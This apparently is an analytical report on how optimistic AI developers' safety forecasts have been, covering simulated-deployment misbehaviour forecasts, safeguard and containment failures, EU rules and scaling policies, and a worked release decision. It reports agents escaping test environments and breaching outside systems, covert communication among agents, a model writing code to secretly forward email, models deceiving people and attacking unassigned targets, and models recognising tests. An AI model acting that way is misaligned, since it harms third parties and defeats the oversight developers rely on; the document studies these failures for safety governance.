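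As an alternative, OpenAI simulates a release. It takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write its own. Another model counts how often the new answers contain each kind of misbehaviour, and this rate is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI measures the rate in real conversations in the same way. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so they looked much like real ones.

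Williams and colleagues made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The table shows seven of them, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Observed rate as a multiple of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser as a calculator while presenting it as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 |
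| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 |

Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, 7 were too high and 1 was exact. This is only weak evidence of optimism. If errors in both directions were equally likely and the categories were independent, there would be about an 18% chance that at least 12 of the 19 wrong forecasts were too low.

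The median observed rate was 1.2 times the forecast, and 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of 2. The mean was 2.4 times the forecast because of a very large error in the browser category, and would be 1.5 times without it. When the right correction factor is uncertain, the mean matters rather than the median, so a developer using this record to correct a forecast for a new kind of misbehaviour should multiply it by about 2.4.

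That factor may already be out of date. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the product, and say they have since fixed what was probably the main difference. They estimate that simulating the product perfectly would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. Testing the fix will require comparing forecasts for later releases with actual results.

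OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that OpenAI recorded them publicly in advance. According to the paper, however, OpenAI registered its first forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts before the researchers looked at the outcomes. The researchers therefore couldn't fit the new forecasts to the outcomes, but OpenAI couldn't have used those forecasts to decide on the release.

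The forecasts made before the release were not significantly better than either assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model or extrapolating from tests with difficult prompts. Even in the final analysis, the previous model's rate was the better forecast for 9 of the 20 categories. The simulation helped most when behaviour changed a lot. Across three releases, when a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

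All this evidence concerns fairly common misbehaviour. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations. Many of the most serious failures are probably at least this rare.

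A forecast for known kinds of misbehaviour also leaves out new ones. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI thought the behaviour might have come from training the model to resist malicious instructions, but was uncertain. Safety training may therefore make a model less safe in other ways.

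Agents are also harder to simulate than chatbots because their results depend on files and websites that change. Williams and colleagues simulated 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. They do not report how GPT-5.5 behaved in real sessions.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because OpenAI and other developers usually can't share private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

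The available evidence gives a rough estimate of forecast error for common misbehaviour in ordinary chat. That estimate comes from one developer's study of its own models, so it may not hold for other developers' models. The evidence doesn't show the size or direction of forecast error for rare misbehaviour or for agents.

### Whether safeguards hold

Some of the forecasts by Williams and colleagues concern how often models produce content they were trained to refuse, such as help with violent crime. Their detailed results cover nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, or 27 forecasts. The observed rate was higher than forecast in 18 cases, lower in 8 and the same in 1. The median ratio of observed to forecast rate was about 1.4.

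These figures suggest mild optimism, although some of the rates were so low that a few responses could change the result. Williams and colleagues also made the forecasts for two of the three releases retrospectively. A bigger limitation is that the conversations came from ordinary users, while someone determined to misuse a model can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a test with 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of finding nothing, but 100,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

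*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study done mostly at Anthropic, examines how to predict rare failures from a small test. The researchers estimated each harmful request's probability of success rather than only recording whether it succeeded. They then used the ten highest probabilities in the test to forecast the highest probability among many more requests.

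In one test that used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual value. Forecasts that accurate could distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 1 million, but not from one of 1 in 5,000.

Across all the paper's tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they more often erred on the side of caution. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to a transformed version of all the probabilities, were too low 72% of the time. Both methods used the same models and requests, so whether the forecasts tended to be optimistic depended on the method.

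However, Jones and colleagues only simulated the release. They drew both the test requests and the later ones from the same collection, written by another model. Real attackers change their approach when a safeguard stops them and look for weaknesses that the tests missed. Forecasts would probably be more optimistic against such attackers, but this study can't show by how much.

The record does not show whether forecasts about deliberate attacks are optimistic or pessimistic, or by how much, so the factor of 1.4 should not be used to correct them.

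### Whether test environments contain the system

Developers test dangerous capabilities in environments that are supposed to be isolated from other systems. They rarely state a probability that the isolation will hold, but running the test implies that they consider the probability high enough.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran such evaluations in a secure environment. According to the same report, before the breach, agents had used an internal system to communicate in unexpected ways in May, then compromised it and caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

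OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. A developer that counts only the failures it detects itself will therefore overestimate how well its environments work.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had used an unsanctioned channel. This undermines any estimate that treats the agents as independent, because many of them could fail together, as the backup generators at Fukushima did. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the text that beSpacific (2026) reposted, so this was a brief check rather than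 a full audit.

Anthropic's failures had a different cause, a configuration error that left four of its models connected to the internet during cyber tests, although the models had been told they had no internet access. All four gained access to outside systems. Newsbomb's *Anthropic*, a Greek news report on the company's stock-market filing, adds that Anthropic found no sign that the models had worked together or tried to hide what they did.

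TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* distinguishes cases where a model defeated its isolation from cases where engineers had set up the test wrongly. Both count against a forecast that the environment would hold, but only the first kind shows that a model could defeat working isolation. A developer that wants to know how strong its barriers are should therefore record the two separately.

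*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases in July and August at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents in September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). On 20 September, one of its models escaped from a restricted training environment (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*), so OpenAI had evidently not fixed every weakness after the first failures.

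Suppose five leading developers each have a 1% chance per year of such a failure. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least three developers having one in the same year would be about 1 in 100,000. Developers use similar methods, so their failures may well have common causes, but even then the chance could not exceed 1.7%. If each developer's yearly risk were 20% and the failures were independent, the chance would be about 6%. Anyone who was nearly certain that these environments would hold was therefore too optimistic.

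The record is enough to infer the direction of error in containment forecasts, but not to calculate a correction factor, because developers have published neither the failure rate they expected nor the number of tests they ran.

### The missing denominator

OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026). That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the companies ran their systems. For example, 20,000 incidents would be a rate of 1 in 10,000 if there were 200 million runs, but 1 in 100 if there were 2 million.

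The counts also measure different things. Cross's five cases are known breaches, while the tens of thousands are incidents that investigators were still examining. Inc. Russia reports that California mentions at least 80 cyber incidents in its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, and no court has yet assessed the state's claims.

An increase in reported incidents may only mean that companies are looking harder. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that in July one of its models had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anyone who counted incidents by disclosure date would place this one three months too late.

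Successful containment gets less attention than failure, but in October the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that its isolated test environment had stopped a model made by Alibaba from uploading a file to a server in Beijing. Cohere estimated that the model behaved like this in fewer than 1 in 100,000 calls, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload*. Cohere competes with Alibaba, but it published its raw records so that others could check them.

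In AISI's tests, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to Cross. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4.5% to 14%. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that one agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

The AISI rate is thousands of times higher than Cohere's, but the two can't be compared directly because AISI counted whole runs, each of which may involve many calls to a model, and the models and tasks were different. Neither rate measures how often agents would do such things in ordinary use.

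METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To estimate an incident rate, the companies would also have to record how many runs ended without an incident, and under what conditions.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Many safety assessments use words instead of probabilities. If a developer calls a risk "low" and an incident follows, the developer may have been wrong or just unlucky. No outcome can disprove a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability.

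Forecasts are much easier to check when they are stated as numbers rather than words. Suppose a developer gives each of 20 systems a 5% chance of a serious incident, and 4 of them have one. If the forecasts were right and the incidents independent, the chance of at least 4 would be only 1.6%, so the forecasts were probably too optimistic. If the developer had called all 20 risks "low", it would be much harder to tell whether the forecasts were too optimistic, because some readers would take "low" to mean 1% and others 20%.

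Even numerical forecasts can be hard to compare, because models and their use keep changing. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than between models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation. A forecast that is right in the first week can be wrong in the fifth, so the developer has to say which period it covers.

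Release decisions limit which forecasts anyone can check, because the systems a developer holds back produce no outcomes. This selection makes the developer's forecasts for released systems look more optimistic than its forecasts as a whole.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) discusses a related problem in software development. A company that approves changes based on tests alone stops observing how those changes affect users, and may not notice when its tests become less reliable. The paper recommends measuring the effects of a random sample of approved changes in a live experiment. If necessary, the company could do the same with some of the changes it would have rejected.

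An AI developer could check its safety forecasts by choosing some of its approved systems at random, monitoring them much more closely, and comparing what it finds with the original forecasts. This would show how accurate its forecasts are for the systems it releases, but not for those it holds back. It can't responsibly release a random sample of those systems to find out when it thinks they may be dangerous.

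## What current AI release rules do about optimistic assessments

The European Union already asks AI developers, through a code of practice, to consider how accurate earlier safety assessments have been. Independent experts wrote the code to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025 (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

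The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask developers to identify each large-scale risk, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin in that decision. The margin has to be "appropriate" for the risk and allow for:

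- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or the "historical accuracy of similar assessments";
- failures of safeguards, which people may bypass or switch off.

Before putting the model on the market, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must detail the margin and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold.

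### What the margin clause leaves open

The clause doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. It also doesn't define which assessments count as similar. A developer could count only its own assessments or include its competitors', and could limit them to one kind of risk or cover all kinds. Road and rail planners face the same problem when they choose a reference class.

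People who agree on the record of forecast errors can still choose different safety margins. With a 1% threshold, correcting by the median error in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 (a factor of 1.2) would allow a stated risk of up to 0.83%. Correcting by the mean error (a factor of 2.4) would allow only 0.42%. The clause permits either correction. Both factors come from forecasts of common misbehaviour rather than the large-scale harm that the Code covers.

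Developers may state their estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely". A developer could then add a margin by treating every moderate risk as high. But the AI Office can't tell whether the margin is large enough unless the developer states how much risk each word stands for.

The items on the list overlap, so a developer that makes a separate allowance for each one may correct for the same error twice. Suppose harm has been three times as frequent as a developer's assessments stated, and under-elicitation alone accounts for a factor of 2. The factor of 3 already includes under-elicitation. If the developer multiplies the two, it gets a factor of 6 and releases only systems with a stated risk below 0.17%, when the correct limit would have been 0.33%.

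Other parts of the Code address selective reporting. The developer has to report all relevant test results, which makes it harder to repeat a test until the model passes and show only the pass. The developer also has to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

After release, the developer must give independent evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similar to or safer than one already judged safe. This access helps evaluators find capabilities that the developer's own tests missed. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

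### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had not signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories. The AI Act still applies to companies that haven't signed, but they can show that they comply in another way, which need not include this margin.

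The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and order corrective measures. If the information is insufficient, it can also test a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* gives the maximum fine as 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

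Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the developers of the most advanced models. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had left test environments, and in early November it sent both companies more questions.

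Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Without a full count of incidents, the AI Office can't check a developer's claims about the accuracy of its past assessments.

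Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not fined either company at that point.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, a developer's forecast that a model will stay in its test environment comes under the law only after the forecast has proved wrong.

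The fines are for breaking the rules, so a developer that follows every step of the Code and still makes optimistic forecasts doesn't automatically face a penalty. By contrast, a bank's capital multiplier rises whenever its losses exceed its forecasts too often.

### Warning levels and buffers

Some developers used margins before the Code existed. In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in the company's models' effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). Anthropic aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of 6 below the dangerous level. It chose 6 to exceed the fourfold growth allowed between tests.

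Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The tests should give a warning at 100. A model that just passes could grow to almost 400 units before the next test, still below 600, so the buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 for errors in the tests themselves. If poor elicitation delayed the warning until 200 units, a model that just passed could reach almost 800 units before the next test, well above the danger point.

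Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) uses an informal forecast in place of the company's earlier fixed buffer. The forecast estimates how much test results will rise with more training and better elicitation before the next full assessment. It is more flexible than a fixed buffer, but it lets optimism affect the margin as well as the assessment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved further from fixed triggers. It centres on risk reports, some of which outsiders review, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next safety level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0.

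*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views, acknowledges the move away from hard commitments but points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the new structure. A risk report can explain a particular model better than a fixed rule can, but it also gives the company more room for judgment when it wants to release the model.

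Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets an alert level for its tests, which is meant to show when a model may reach a dangerous capability before the next round of testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly calls for closer study of a model when its test scores suggest it may have reached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI (2026) describes this framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of it to the legal requirements of the EU and California.

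An alert level depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete cyber tasks that take an expert 8 hours, and it tests its models every six months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 8 months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, it will grow by a factor of 1.7 between tests, so the alert should be set at 4.8 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, AISI's later estimate, the factor is 2.4 and the alert should be set at 3.3 hours. If the later estimate is correct, a developer that relied on the first could pass a model at just under 4.8 hours and have one that completes tasks of about 11.5 hours by the next test.

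### Treating a level as reached

Developers sometimes treat a model as dangerous when they can't rule out that it is, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did the same in February 2026 for the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex.

This can be sensible even if the model is probably harmless. Suppose extra safeguards would lose 0.1 units of value, and releasing a dangerous model without them would lose 5 units on average. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.1/5, or 2%. However, developers rarely state how small the chance has to be before they consider a danger ruled out. In this example, a developer that ruled out any danger with a chance below 10% would leave out worthwhile safeguards whenever the chance was between 2% and 10%.

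OpenAI applied the rule to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the full capabilities.

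Reaching the highest level therefore did not block the release, but it made the decision depend on a forecast that the safeguards would hold. Forecasts of this kind have no adequate track record. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, before Astra's release, AISI had tested a version of it with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In simulations, the model attacked targets it had not been told to attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate would fall to about 0.3% if the filters stopped 99% of these attacks, but only to about 2.9% if they stopped 90%, so a small difference in how well the filters work can change the risk tenfold.

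OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. This decision didn't need much of a margin for optimism, because models can often recognise tests, which makes bad behaviour in a test stronger evidence than good behaviour.

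### Outside review and safety cases

Virkkunen described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to test their most advanced models, including by trying to make them misbehave, but it doesn't require the testers to be outsiders. The provision for independent evaluators comes from the Code.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could see failed tests and abandoned versions that a final report might omit, so they could help counter selection as well as deliberate understatement. They could also record the original forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. How much they help will depend on whether they can publish what they find and whether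 the developer can replace them.

Laws can also require audits, as one in Illinois does. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework would miss optimism that the framework permits. To find it, the auditor would have to compare past forecasts with outcomes.

Outside reviewers need something specific to review, such as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

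A safety case can show where each forecast enters the argument. If the case depends on a claim that filters will stop 99% of attacks, a reviewer can look up how well similar filters have worked and correct that figure. The reviewer can't do this with a report that only calls the overall risk "low". A safety case doesn't make the forecasts themselves less optimistic, because the developer usually writes it and chooses the evidence.

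In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a training run. This requirement would cover dangers that arise before release, including a model's escape from its training or testing environment. Developers would also have to forecast capabilities that the model doesn't have yet. Frequent reviews would make forecasting easier, because each forecast would need to cover only a short period of further training.

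### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold, like the 1% limit in the release example, caps the probability of harm. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks it can complete.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. It would give risk thresholds a larger role if risk estimates became more reliable. The Code, which Anderljung later helped draft as a vice-chair, takes a similar approach. Developers must define their levels in terms of capabilities and may add risk estimates.

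The case for relying on capabilities is that a probability of harm combines several uncertain estimates. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous capability, a 20% chance that someone then gets past the safeguards, and a 50% chance that this leads to a serious incident. Its estimate of the overall risk is therefore 1%. If each estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5, the actual risk is about 3.4%. Testers can investigate the first estimate directly, but the other two depend on what people will do after release.

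A capability threshold still depends on these other estimates, but they are harder to see because they are built into the choice of threshold. For example, a developer may decide that a model that completes fewer than half of a set of hacking tasks has less than a 1% chance of causing a serious incident. If incidents then follow 3% of such releases, the test scores may have been accurate and the assumed link between scores and harm wrong. The developer can discover this only if it recorded the 1% estimate.

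Probabilities also let a developer apply a correction factor and compare different risks. A developer that uses capability thresholds can keep much of this advantage by recording the probability each threshold is meant to represent. The Code allows this but doesn't require it.

### Whether any rule uses a measured record

No published rule for AI releases appears to base its margin on the measured accuracy of past forecasts. The Code comes closest because it mentions historical accuracy, but a developer can take that accuracy into account without calculating anything. Anthropic's factor of 6 came from the planned interval between tests. OpenAI has measured how accurate its forecasts of common misbehaviour were, but it does not appear to have published a release threshold based on the results.

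A developer may have calculated such a margin privately. The details would be in its report to the AI Office, which has to protect confidential information.

The Code could help create the missing record. Under Measure 1.1, developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. They may give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. Anyone with access to the estimates could later check them. Suppose developers make 12 independent estimates, each with a date by which they see only a 10% chance of reaching the next level. If models reached that level by the given date in 4 of the 12 cases, the estimates were probably too optimistic, because accurate estimates would produce 4 or more such cases only 2.6% of the time.

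That record would show how much to allow for future improvement, but not how often safeguards fail. To learn that, developers would need to compare their safeguard forecasts with what happens after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office and the signatories met in July 2026 and discussed how such information could complement tests before release.

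## A release decision worked through with the corrections

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release an AI system to the public. The figures here are invented. The stakes are the same as in the earlier release example, a gain of 1 unit against a loss of 99, so the threshold is 1%. The safety team puts the risk at 0.1%. At that risk, releasing the system would gain 0.9 units on average.

The developer's records show that incidents have been three times as frequent as the team stated, which brings the risk to 0.3%. The safety argument might also be unsound. The developer puts the chance of that at 2%, and the chance of an incident in that case at 20%. The full risk is then

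0.98 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.69%

The developer's earlier systems delivered 60% of their forecast benefits. If releasing the system costs almost nothing, cutting its forecast benefit by 40% lowers the gain to 0.6 units and the threshold to 0.60%. The risk is now above the threshold, so the developer should hold the system back.

| Corrections applied | Risk | Threshold | Average result of releasing | Decision |
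|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 1.00% | +0.90 | Release |
| Factor of 3 | 0.30% | 1.00% | +0.70 | Release |
| Unsound argument | 0.50% | 1.00% | +0.50 | Release |
| Haircut | 0.10% | 0.60% | +0.50 | Release |
| Factor of 3 and unsound argument | 0.69% | 1.00% | +0.31 | Release |
| Factor of 3 and haircut | 0.30% | 0.60% | +0.30 | Release |
| Unsound argument and haircut | 0.50% | 0.60% | +0.10 | Release |
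| All three | 0.69% | 0.60% | −0.09 | Hold |

Together, the corrections change the decision from release to hold, but any one or two of them would not be enough. A board that dismissed each correction because the system still passed with it applied would wrongly release the system.

The 2% is the hardest figure to estimate. Ord and colleagues suggest dividing it into the chances that the theory is inadequate, that the model is inadequate, and that the calculations contain a mistake. For an AI system, the theory might be that a system which fails a task in tests can't do it in use. The model might be a set of tests, and the calculations would include the code that scores them. If the developer is 99.5% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the tests and 99.5% sure of the scoring, it is 98% sure of the whole argument. The 98% may be too high. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature*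 and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, although these were largely slips in rounding and copying.

The decision to hold is fragile. The system would barely pass if the correction factor were 2, if the chance of an unsound argument were 1.5%, if the chance of an incident in that case were 15%, or if the haircut were 30%. Nobody could know these figures this precisely. But more than half of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound, so the developer knows to examine the argument. An independent review that catches half of such flaws would raise the expected value of the best choice from zero to about 0.1 units, because the developer could release the system if the review found nothing and hold it otherwise.

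### Checking for double counting

If the factor of 3 already includes incidents caused by unsound arguments, the developer shouldn't add another 0.4 percentage points for them. The risk is then 0.3%, which is below the 0.60% threshold, so the system passes.

To find out, the developer has to look at the incidents behind the factor. Suppose that 2,000 earlier forecasts of 0.1% implied 2 incidents but 6 occurred, 3 of them because the safety argument was unsound. The developer can keep all 6 in the factor and add nothing, which gives a risk of 0.3%. Or it can leave those 3 out, lowering the factor from 3 to 1.5, and add its own estimate of the risk from unsound arguments, for a total of 0.55%. The system passes whether the risk is 0.3% or 0.55%.

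The two results differ because the developer's own estimate implies 8 incidents from unsound arguments in 2,000 releases, but only 3 occurred. If the estimate were right, the chance of 3 or fewer would be about 4%, so the estimate was probably too pessimistic for the earlier systems. It could still be right for a new system that differs from them.

No AI developer has a record this long for serious incidents, so a developer would probably have to estimate the factor from forecasts of larger risks. That factor can be far too small when applied to smaller ones. Suppose the same 6 incidents had followed 200 forecasts of 1%. The factor would still be 3, but incidents due to unsound arguments would have occurred in 1.5% of releases. That 1.5% would also apply to a new system with a stated risk of 0.1%, because an argument doesn't become sounder when its conclusion is more favourable. The new system's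 risk would therefore be about 1.65%, whereas multiplying its stated risk by 3 would give only 0.3%.

Two other overlaps are easy to miss. If the developer adds the 0.4 percentage points before multiplying by 3, it gets 1.5%, which triples an allowance that was never part of the team's forecast. The haircut also overlaps with the risk if incidents forced the developer to withdraw some earlier systems before they brought much benefit, because the 40% shortfall then already includes part of the harm from incidents.

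### Releasing to fewer people

The developer could also offer the system only to vetted partners. Suppose this keeps half of the corrected benefit and a tenth of the loss. The gain is then 0.3 units and the loss 9.9, so the threshold rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 9.9), or 2.9%. A risk of 0.69% is well below that, and the limited release gains 0.23 units on average.

The option of a limited release also makes the test for a full release stricter, because a full release now has to be better than a limited one. On these figures, the developer should release the system to everyone if the risk is below 0.34%, only to partners if it is between 0.34% and 2.9%, and to nobody if it is above 2.9%. A developer that compared a full release only with holding back would release a system with a 0.5% risk to everyone, gaining 0.1 units on average instead of the 0.25 it would gain by releasing only to partners.

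The calculation assumes that the chance of an incident stays the same. That chance may fall, because vetted partners are less likely to misuse the system, or rise if they use it for more demanding work. For the limited release to be worthwhile, the loss also has to shrink by a larger proportion than the benefit. If the loss and the benefit were both halved, the threshold would stay at 0.60% and the limited release would still lose value on average. That could happen if the partners ran power grids or banks, where an incident would do much of its harm.

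Developers released several models this way in 2026. Anthropic judged the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for a broad release in April and gave access to selected technology partners, according to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. It wanted defenders to get ahead before less careful groups had similar models. This is close to the ideal case for a limited release, since defenders can use the model to fix widely used software, which also benefits people without access to the model. Google likewise withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public at first (AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Neither account quantifies the benefit or loss that the restriction removed.

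### Updating the factor after each release

To keep the correction factor up to date, the developer adds each release's stated risk to the number of incidents that the team's forecasts implied. If an incident followed the release, the developer also adds 1 to the number of incidents that happened.

Suppose there have been 6 incidents where the forecasts implied 2, which gives a correction factor of 3. An uneventful release with a stated risk of 0.1% changes the factor to 6/2.001, which is still almost exactly 3. It would take 1,000 such releases to bring the factor down to 2, while a single incident would raise it to about 3.5. If the team starts adjusting its forecasts to offset the factor, the older part of the record no longer applies.

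An uneventful release is more informative about the system itself. If an unsound argument would lead to an incident in 20% of three-month periods, one uneventful period lowers the chance that the argument is unsound from 2% to 1.6%, and a second lowers it to 1.3%. The risk of a full release over the next three months is then 0.56%, below the 0.60% threshold, although the limited release would still be the better choice. This assumes that the partners use the system in ways that would expose a flaw.

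A larger obstacle is that the developer sees outcomes only for systems it released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial or commit another crime only if the judge releases him.

Suppose that, of the systems with a stated risk of 0.1%, half have an actual risk of 0.2% and half have 0.4%. An experienced reviewer can tell them apart and blocks the worse half. The correction factor calculated from the released systems is then 2, although the right factor for the whole group is 3. If the reviewer leaves and the developer applies the factor of 2 to every system, it will underestimate the average risk by a third. In the worked decision, that error would change a hold to a release.

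The usual statistical remedy is to give more weight to released cases that resemble the ones held back. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If a developer has never released a system with a certain warning sign, it has no similar case to give more weight to. The paper proposes using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill some of the gaps. For example, a developer could count a system as dangerous if every reviewer would have blocked it.

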